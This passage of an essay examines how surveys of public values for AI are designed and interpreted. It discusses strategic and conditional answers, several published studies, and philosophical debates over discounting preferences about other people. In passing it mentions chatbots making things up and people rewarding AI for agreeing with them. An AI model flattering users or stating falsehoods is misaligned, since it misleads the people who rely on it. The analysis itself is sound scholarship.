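Participants can sway an average by exaggerating their ratings, and this formula gave them another way to gain influence by exaggerating. Only the participant who wrote a criterion saw it, so only she rated it. If she gave it +10, its weight was 10 × 1 = 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated +5 on average also had a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, so one person's extreme rating could count as much as moderate ratings from 16 people.

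Hitzig and colleagues present the score as a way to diagnose differences between models, and they do not treat higher scores as always better. Respondents may not have taken advantage of the formula, but those who habitually give extreme ratings would have the same effect without intending to. The shorter version of the criteria partly avoids this problem because it merges similar criteria and keeps at most four that are popular and compatible with each other. However, it also favours the dominant views in the sample.

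The ratings partly predict what people choose. In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scored reply in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores agreed more often with the group's combined ranking, on about three-quarters of the pairs. Because the scores pool everyone's criteria, these results show that a group's stated criteria help predict the group's choices, but not whether each person chooses according to the criteria they wrote.

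OpenAI could award bonuses and further paid work for thoughtful submissions. This encourages careful work, but it may also have given participants another reason to choose the reply they expected a thoughtful person to prefer.

### Choosing for oneself and for the country

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) asked a similar pair of questions about whole constitutions. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses language models to draft principles from the reasons people give for preferring one chatbot reply to another and from general statements of how people want AI to behave. They compared the resulting constitution with one drafted by an older method, which infers principles from people's choices without using their reasons.

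Fifty-one people read both constitutions. They said which they would prefer personally, and then which they would prefer for governing AI behaviour for the US population.

| | Personally | For governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the grounded constitution | 41 | 40 |
| Preferred the older method's constitution | 10 | 10 |
| Tie | 0 | 1 |

The published totals are almost identical, but they are consistent with anything from one person changing her answer to 21 of the 51 people changing theirs. In the latter case, ten people would have moved from the older constitution to the grounded one and ten the other way, with the tie accounting for the remaining person.

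People's explanations changed between the personal choice and the governing choice. Fairness came up in 7 explanations of the first and 13 of the second, while mentions of tone fell from 9 to 5. Accuracy was the most common reason for both, with 19 and 18 mentions. So participants seem to have understood that the second question was about more than their own convenience, and most found that the same constitution suited both purposes.

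The comparison gave participants little reason to answer the two questions differently. Some participants saw the grounded constitution as concerned with ethics and the other as concerned with style. Someone who wants an AI that favours her would have reason to answer differently only if one of the constitutions said the AI should do that. A better test would compare a constitution that requires the AI to put its user first with one that requires it to treat everyone equally.

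In a second survey, 50 different people each rated six individual principles. On a scale from 1 to 5, principles from the older constitution scored 4.57 for personal agreement and 4.44 for governing AI generally. Those from the grounded constitution scored 4.44 and 4.39. People may be slightly more hesitant to apply a principle to everyone than to endorse it themselves, but the differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 0.2.

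The same survey found no significant difference between the two sets of principles on either measure, but four out of five people preferred the grounded constitution when they saw it whole. This is a problem for exercises like the one in Polis, where people vote on one statement at a time. They can honestly approve of every statement and still dislike the resulting constitution because it leaves out something they care about or gives too much space to something trivial.

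### What people ask for and what they reward

The general statements in that study came from PRISM, a public dataset that combines a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries with records of their live conversations with language models. The survey asked people to imagine they were instructing an AI and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave. The exercise was openly hypothetical, so respondents had little reason to answer strategically. They also had to come up with their own principles instead of choosing from a list.

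Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the only value that close to half of respondents asked for.

| Value | Share who asked for it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness and friendliness | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Safety from harm | 21% |
| Equality and social justice | 12% |

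People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sourced facts, some wanted the consensus of experts, and some wanted the AI to say things that experts or the public would rather not hear. These wishes could easily conflict. People disagreed more openly about whether an AI should seem human, with 57% of those who mentioned it in favour and 33% against.

Only 12% mentioned equality or fair treatment. This is compatible with surveys in which an AI that acts for the good of society is the favourite option, because people can sincerely support an idea that wouldn't have occurred to them. But it suggests that impartiality is less prominent in most people's thinking than its popularity on a list implies. The answers averaged only 40 words, and respondents typically spent 13 minutes on the entire survey, so they probably wrote whatever came to mind first. Recent news about chatbots making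 things up may have made them think of truthfulness.

The percentages also depend on who codes the answers, since two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately. Bell and colleagues instead counted keywords in the PRISM survey and found that 33% of answers mentioned factual accuracy and 11.5% mentioned fairness, which is close to the 12% above.

They then compared these general statements with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people choose the better of two chatbot replies and explain why.

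| Theme | How people say AI should behave (PRISM) | Why they preferred a reply (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 33.1% | 25.1% |
| Tone | 25.5% | 3.6% |
| Fairness | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Safety | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Ethics | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Directness | 8.3% | 14.2% |

The low figure for fairness is weak evidence that people praise fairness in surveys without meaning it and reward directness in practice. The two datasets come from different people, and Bell and colleagues explain the gap differently. A person comparing two explanations of photosynthesis has no occasion to mention fairness. If models already behave acceptably on some matter, both replies will be acceptable and that matter won't decide between them. The figure does show, however, that a developer who trained only on such comparisons would learn almost nothing about fairness.

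Ratings are also an imperfect measure of how much people value truthfulness, because people can only reward it if they recognise it. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined factual claims in 50 of the PRISM conversations, they allowed up to 30 minutes to check each one. Someone chatting with a model will rarely spend that long. She may sincerely want the truth and still rate a confident mistake highly, in which case her stated preference is a better guide to what she wants than her rating.

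PRISM allows a more direct comparison because the same people completed the survey and rated replies in conversation. A researcher could check whether people who asked for balanced answers gave higher ratings to replies that presented several sides. Conversations in which the user held a strong opinion would be the most informative, because a balanced reply would deny the user the pleasure of hearing the model agree.

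### When people explain their choices by what others would do

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys in which people give their own views and vote on ideas written by other participants. Its *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries said how societies should share the wealth that AI creates. The paper reports no question about what participants thought other people wanted, but participants drew on beliefs about others when explaining their answers.

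Participants were asked to choose between a future with guaranteed jobs and one with a guaranteed income, and 52% preferred the jobs while 39% preferred the income. Many who preferred jobs said that work gave their own lives purpose, but others were thinking about other people. One predicted that many people on a guaranteed income would just drink, take drugs, eat and sleep. Agreement with that statement ranged from 19% among Buddhist participants to 79% among people aged 56 to 65.

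Someone who votes for guaranteed jobs on these grounds is sincere, but her choice depends on a prediction about other people that may be false. She might change her mind if a trial of guaranteed incomes showed that most recipients stayed busy, whereas someone who wants a job for its own sake would not. Both cast the same vote, so researchers can tell them apart only by reading their explanations.

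Trust in officials may matter in a similar way. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But 67% wanted a global AI fund to deliver its resources as cash sent straight to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them, which would fit the 56% who said they distrusted their government. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it, and the answers may also differ because one question is about a local community and the other about a worldwide fund.

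### None of the exercises reports a test for strategic answers

No organiser, even in the moderated deliberative polls, randomly varied whether participants thought their answers would count, or told some of them how others had answered to see whether they changed their own answers. The table shows the conditions under which people answered in each exercise above.

| Exercise | Whose view it asked for | Reason to think answers would count | Contact with others' answers | How organisers combined them |
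|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | What the AI "should" do | Instructions said the result would train a chatbot | Voted on others' statements | Multiplied agreement across two groups |
| OpenAI's rankings | The participant's own, then what is best for the world | The company does not say what it told participants | Did not see criteria that others wrote | Compared own-preference rankings with the Model Spec, then reviewed internally |
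| Grounded Constitutional AI | The participant's own, then what should govern AI for the US population | The constitutions were only candidates | Read principles drafted from others' comments | Counted preferences |
| PRISM survey | The participant's own | The question was hypothetical | Wrote in their own words | Researchers sorted answers by value |
| Global Dialogues, round 8 | Mostly the participant's own | Organisers hoped to inform policy | Voted on others' explanations | Reported percentages |

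The Americans who wrote rules for a real chatbot in Collective Constitutional AI had a motive to answer strategically, and respondents to the PRISM survey had almost none, yet objectivity was prominent in both exercises. The first group asked for unbiased answers, and 18% of PRISM respondents said they did not want an AI to be biased or to push its opinions on users. The wish for a neutral AI therefore probably doesn't depend on people trying to influence a developer, but this evidence is weak. The two exercises used different samples and formats, and comparing them can't rule out the other explanations, since someone who repeats a respectable phrase would do so in both.

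The votes from Collective Constitutional AI, published by Huang and colleagues, could also help show whether participants voted sincerely. The researchers merged similar statements only after the voting, so some participants will have voted on two versions of the same idea. Someone who agreed with one version and rejected the other may have had no settled view, or may have noticed a difference in wording that the merging removed. Participants who voted down competing statements to help a favourite subject would instead have rejected popular statements on many subjects and approved every statement on one.

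## Should answers that take account of other people be discounted?

Even if a developer could tell which respondents had other people in mind when they asked for an impartial AI, the developer would still have to decide whether those answers should count as much as the others. Philosophers have debated a similar question about utilitarianism, which in one common form holds that the best policy is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall.

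### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person wants for herself, from external preferences, about what other people should get. In one of his examples, a white applicant might want a law school to exclude Black applicants because this would improve his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he holds them in contempt, which is an external one. Dworkin thought a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, because counting external ones is a form of "double counting".

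Suppose an office's AI assistant has time to help either Ana or Ben. The help is worth 10 points to Ana and 6 to Ben, so Ana should get it. But Chloe, who gains nothing directly, is fond of Ben, and seeing him get the help would be worth 5 points to her. If her fondness counts, Ben wins by 11 to 10. His benefit is then counted twice, once for him and once for his friend, and Ana loses because she is less popular.

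The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that ignoring Chloe's wish would undercount her, since she cares about Ben's success and her feelings have not been counted. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, but favours leaving out most external preferences for a different reason. Utilitarians add up preferences because they think everyone matters equally, and a preference that treats some people as mattering more than others conflicts with that belief.

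Robert Goodin proposed "input filters", which remove certain preferences before the rest are added up. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to remove preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He originally kept altruistic preferences, such as the extra weight people give to their families, but later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be removed. Harsanyi's first filter would remove the answer "AI should treat immigrants worse". His second would also remove "AI should care about strangers", if the respondent said it for the strangers' sake.

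The second filter would not necessarily lead to a selfish AI, because the developer can make the AI impartial by giving everyone's interests equal weight. In the earlier self-driving car example, residents who cared only about their own safety would give answers that, taken together, support making every car impartial.

Discounting these answers to avoid double counting makes sense only if everyone affected is surveyed. A company that surveys its own users may reach a tenant who uses an assistant to negotiate rent, but not the landlord. Children and future generations do not answer either. A respondent's concern for these people may be the only way their interests enter the result, in which case those interests are counted only once.

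### Answers as judgements about the common good

Dworkin's filter fits decisions about who gets what better than questions about shared rules. A respondent who says whether AI assistants should lie for their owners is giving a view about how everyone's assistant should behave. If the developer removes the part of that view that concerns other people, all that remains is whether such lies would be useful to the respondent.

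Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought of voting as a judgement about the common good. Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* opens with a passage in which Rousseau writes that each voter "states his opinion on this matter", meaning what the general will is. On this view, a voter who loses was mistaken about the general will. Estlund had earlier developed a similar theory in his thesis, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), where he distinguished how democratic theory should interpret votes from how people actually vote and how they ought to.

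Two people who choose different rules can both be right if each says "this rule is best for me", but they disagree if each says "this rule is best for everyone". The philosophy paper *Democracy* draws a similar contrast between popular votes, which on one interpretation combine preferences, and committee votes, which combine judgements. A committee member who ranks job applicants by how much she would enjoy their company is not doing what the committee asked. If a survey of AI values works like a committee vote, the answers to discount are the selfish ones, not those that take account of other people.

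The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust a count of judgements. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) revisit Condorcet's ideas and Rousseau's in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*. Respondents who repeat what they think society believes are not judging independently, so the calculation no longer holds. If all 101 copy the same person, the majority is right only 60% of the time. A judgement about what would be good for other people can therefore add evidence, but a guess at their opinions adds much less.

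Conditional preferences are harder to classify. Dworkin would not count a person's wish to have less of something provided that others have more, because it depends on her moral views about what others should get. Chang thinks this goes too far because it implies, for instance, that a planner should ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and look for ways to make them do less of it. He would count moral convictions about how a person wants to live, but not convictions about how others should live. The preference of someone who will accept an impartial assistant only if everyone else must have one fits both categories, because she is choosing for herself but her choice depends on a rule for others.

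Her answer is as sincere as an unconditional one, and dropping the condition would misreport it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that developers already lose qualifications such as "if requested" and "age-appropriate" when they record preferences as choices between two replies. Developers could instead use mathematical models in which one person's preferences depend on other people's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes such models but warns that they do not show whether the influence is good. In these models, a woman who wants less for herself because her community expects it of her would look much like one who wants less out of generosity.

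### When a question has two meanings

Even if developers can justify counting both interests and judgements, mixing them in one total can produce a majority for an option that most people neither benefit from nor think best. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave an example of such a vote in 1994. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells it, and the same numbers work for a survey about AI.

Suppose 1,000 people answer the question "What should AI do?" by choosing between an assistant that is loyal to its owner and one that is impartial. The loyal assistant would serve 400 of them better, and the impartial one the other 600. In both groups, 80% believe the impartial assistant is better for society and 20% believe the loyal one is. The 400 think the question is about what they want for themselves, while the 600 think it is about what is best for society.

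| Who would benefit | How they read the question | Choose loyal | Choose impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 who gain from a loyal assistant | What do you want for yourself? | 400 | 0 |
| 600 who gain from an impartial assistant | What is best for society? | 120 | 480 |
| Total | | 520 | 480 |

The loyal assistant wins with 52%. The impartial assistant would have won with 60% if everyone had answered for themselves, and with 80% if everyone had answered for society.

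Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, argues that mistaken beliefs cause this result, not mixed motives. Like Wolff, she takes the common good here to mean what serves the majority. If everybody votes for their own interest, the option that serves more people wins. If one voter then switches to voting for the common good, and judges it correctly, their vote either stays the same or moves to the winner. The same is true of each further voter who switches, so mixing motives does no harm as long as nobody is mistaken.

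She is right that Wolff's result requires mistakes, but his example also requires the mixture. The people who are wrong about the common good would have lost 80% to 20% if everyone had voted on that question. In practice, a developer cannot prevent every mistake but can make clear what the question means. People may also disagree about the common good without anyone being mistaken about the facts, for example if some care more about fairness than about serving the majority.

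Wolff's reversal is probably rare. With these numbers, if the same share of each group reads the question as the table assumes, the loyal assistant wins only when that share exceeds 95%. But even when the ambiguity doesn't change the winner, it can make the result meaningless. If the two groups swapped readings, only 8% would choose the loyal assistant. The same people, with the same interests and beliefs, could produce any level of support from 8% to 52%, depending on how they read the question.

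A clear question solves this problem only if it asks for the view the developer needs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* imagines a survey in which most users say they would personally enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted short stories. That result would show what users would enjoy, but not whether they think the AI should be allowed to generate the stories. A developer who asks for both views separately, as OpenAI did, still has to choose which one to follow, preferably before seeing the results.

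### Correcting, preventing and counting

Whether a developer should discount an answer depends on how the respondent took other people into account. Suppose respondents use the earlier 0-to-10 scale to rate how impartial an AI should be.

| What lies behind the answer | Example | What she would say if she knew the truth about others and decided alone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
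| A false belief about others | She asks for 9 because she wrongly thinks that most people would use a ruthless assistant | 6 | Show her the evidence and ask again |
| Deliberate exaggeration | She wants 6 but answers 10 to raise the average | 6 | Use a counting rule that removes the incentive |
| Considered concern for others | She asks for 8 because strangers' interests matter to her | 8 | Count the answer in full |

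Harsanyi's distinction between "manifest" and "true" preferences supports correcting false beliefs. People act on their manifest preferences, which sometimes result from factual errors or careless reasoning. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully. Harsanyi thought it justifiable to correct a person's preferences if she would approve once she knew about her mistake.

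A developer can apply this test by giving respondents the facts and letting them revise their answers. People tend to overestimate how selfish others are, but lowering everyone's answer by two points to correct for this would be much harder to justify. It would also change the answers of people who never made that mistake and of people who would have kept their answer after learning the facts.

Exaggeration needs a different remedy because the respondent already knows that her answer is not what she wants. Developers cannot fix it by discounting extreme answers, since some people who answer 10 mean it. Using the median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, and nobody has to guess who is being honest. If a respondent wants 8 for the sake of strangers but answers 10 to help them further, the extra two points are not part of her view, even though her motive is generous.

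Considered concern for others is part of a person's view, but it can hide what she needs herself. Suppose a new feature would benefit one blind user by 100 points and leave ten other users worse off by 5 points each. Berndt Rasmussen studies a voting rule that gives people votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. Under this rule, the feature wins 100 to 50 if everyone votes in their own interest. But if the blind user thinks only of the others and votes against it, it loses 150 to 0. The developer should respect her answer as her view of what the AI should do, but also needs to ask what she would gain from the feature.

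A hostile answer can be just as carefully considered. Someone may reflect for years, exaggerate nothing, make no factual error about other people, and still want AI to refuse to help members of a religious minority. The table contains no reason to discount this answer, so a developer who excludes it needs a moral reason, and it would be dishonest to exclude it by calling it uninformed. Harsanyi's reason was that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help her hurt another out of malice.

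### When other people really are selfish

A respondent may ask for a strict rule because she believes that others would choose selfish assistants. If she is right, the developer has nothing to correct and should count her answer in full as a reasonable request for protection. Her answer still depends on how people behave now, so the developer should also ask what she would want if they behaved better. But if she wants 6 and answers 10 to offset selfish answers from others, her own view is still 6, even if she is right about them.

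Some beliefs about others are true partly because so many people act on them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. A job-seeker who wants an AI that helps her use connections may understand her situation correctly. Kazeev and Phan call such preferences rational adaptations to bad institutions, but argue that an AI acting on them would help keep those institutions in place.

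Job-seekers might each be willing to stop using connections if everyone else did too. Asking only what they want from their own assistants would miss this, so the developer could also ask which rule they would want for all assistants. If most wanted an AI that refused to help anyone get round fair hiring, both answers would be sincere, but the second would be the better guide to a shared rule. The developer would also have to consider whether the rule would work. If rivals could use another assistant that did help, one that refused would just put its owner at a disadvantage.

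### Who decides which answers to set aside?

Several recent proposals would have AI follow people's considered values or aspirations instead of their recorded preferences. Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accuracy and honesty but often reward an AI for agreeing with them. They would therefore train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, regardless of the public's recorded preferences. Within these limits, an AI could adapt to different cultures and values.

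They reply to the objection that this is undemocratic by pointing out that a fair procedure can produce bad rules, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of the people the developer paid to rate replies. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the developer would choose better. Their minimum also leaves open whether an honest, law-abiding assistant should favour its user over a stranger. It may even favour the user, since they describe competence as solving the user's actual problem. We would still need the public's answers to decide how far an assistant should favour its user.

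Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want developers to record the reasons behind people's choices, because the choices alone can be ambiguous. In their example, someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure. They describe a method in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The aim is to learn what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than to collect slogans.

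Edelman and colleagues compare such limits on the form of an answer to a grammar, which leaves people free to say what they like. But a limit on form can also exclude content. They list "follow Biblical teachings" among the blanket statements that a less structured survey might collect, but some respondents may hold it as a considered value and find "be kind" empty. Edelman and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to clean up preferences for relying on outside judgements about what counts as full information, but their own method needs someone to judge what counts as a value.

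*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats recorded preferences as information about what matters to people, and argues for standards that the people affected could agree on. Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values would bring those values into the negotiation. But a developer who excludes or overrules such people decides for everyone else. Conitzer and colleagues' worry about removing inconvenient feedback applies here too, especially when the developer profits from one of the answers.

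Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of their minimum standards with the reasons for it, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge them. A developer who filters survey answers could do the same, announcing the filter before collecting answers and publishing the results with and without it. In the office example, Ben would then see that he lost because Chloe's fondness for him did not count, and he could argue that it should have.
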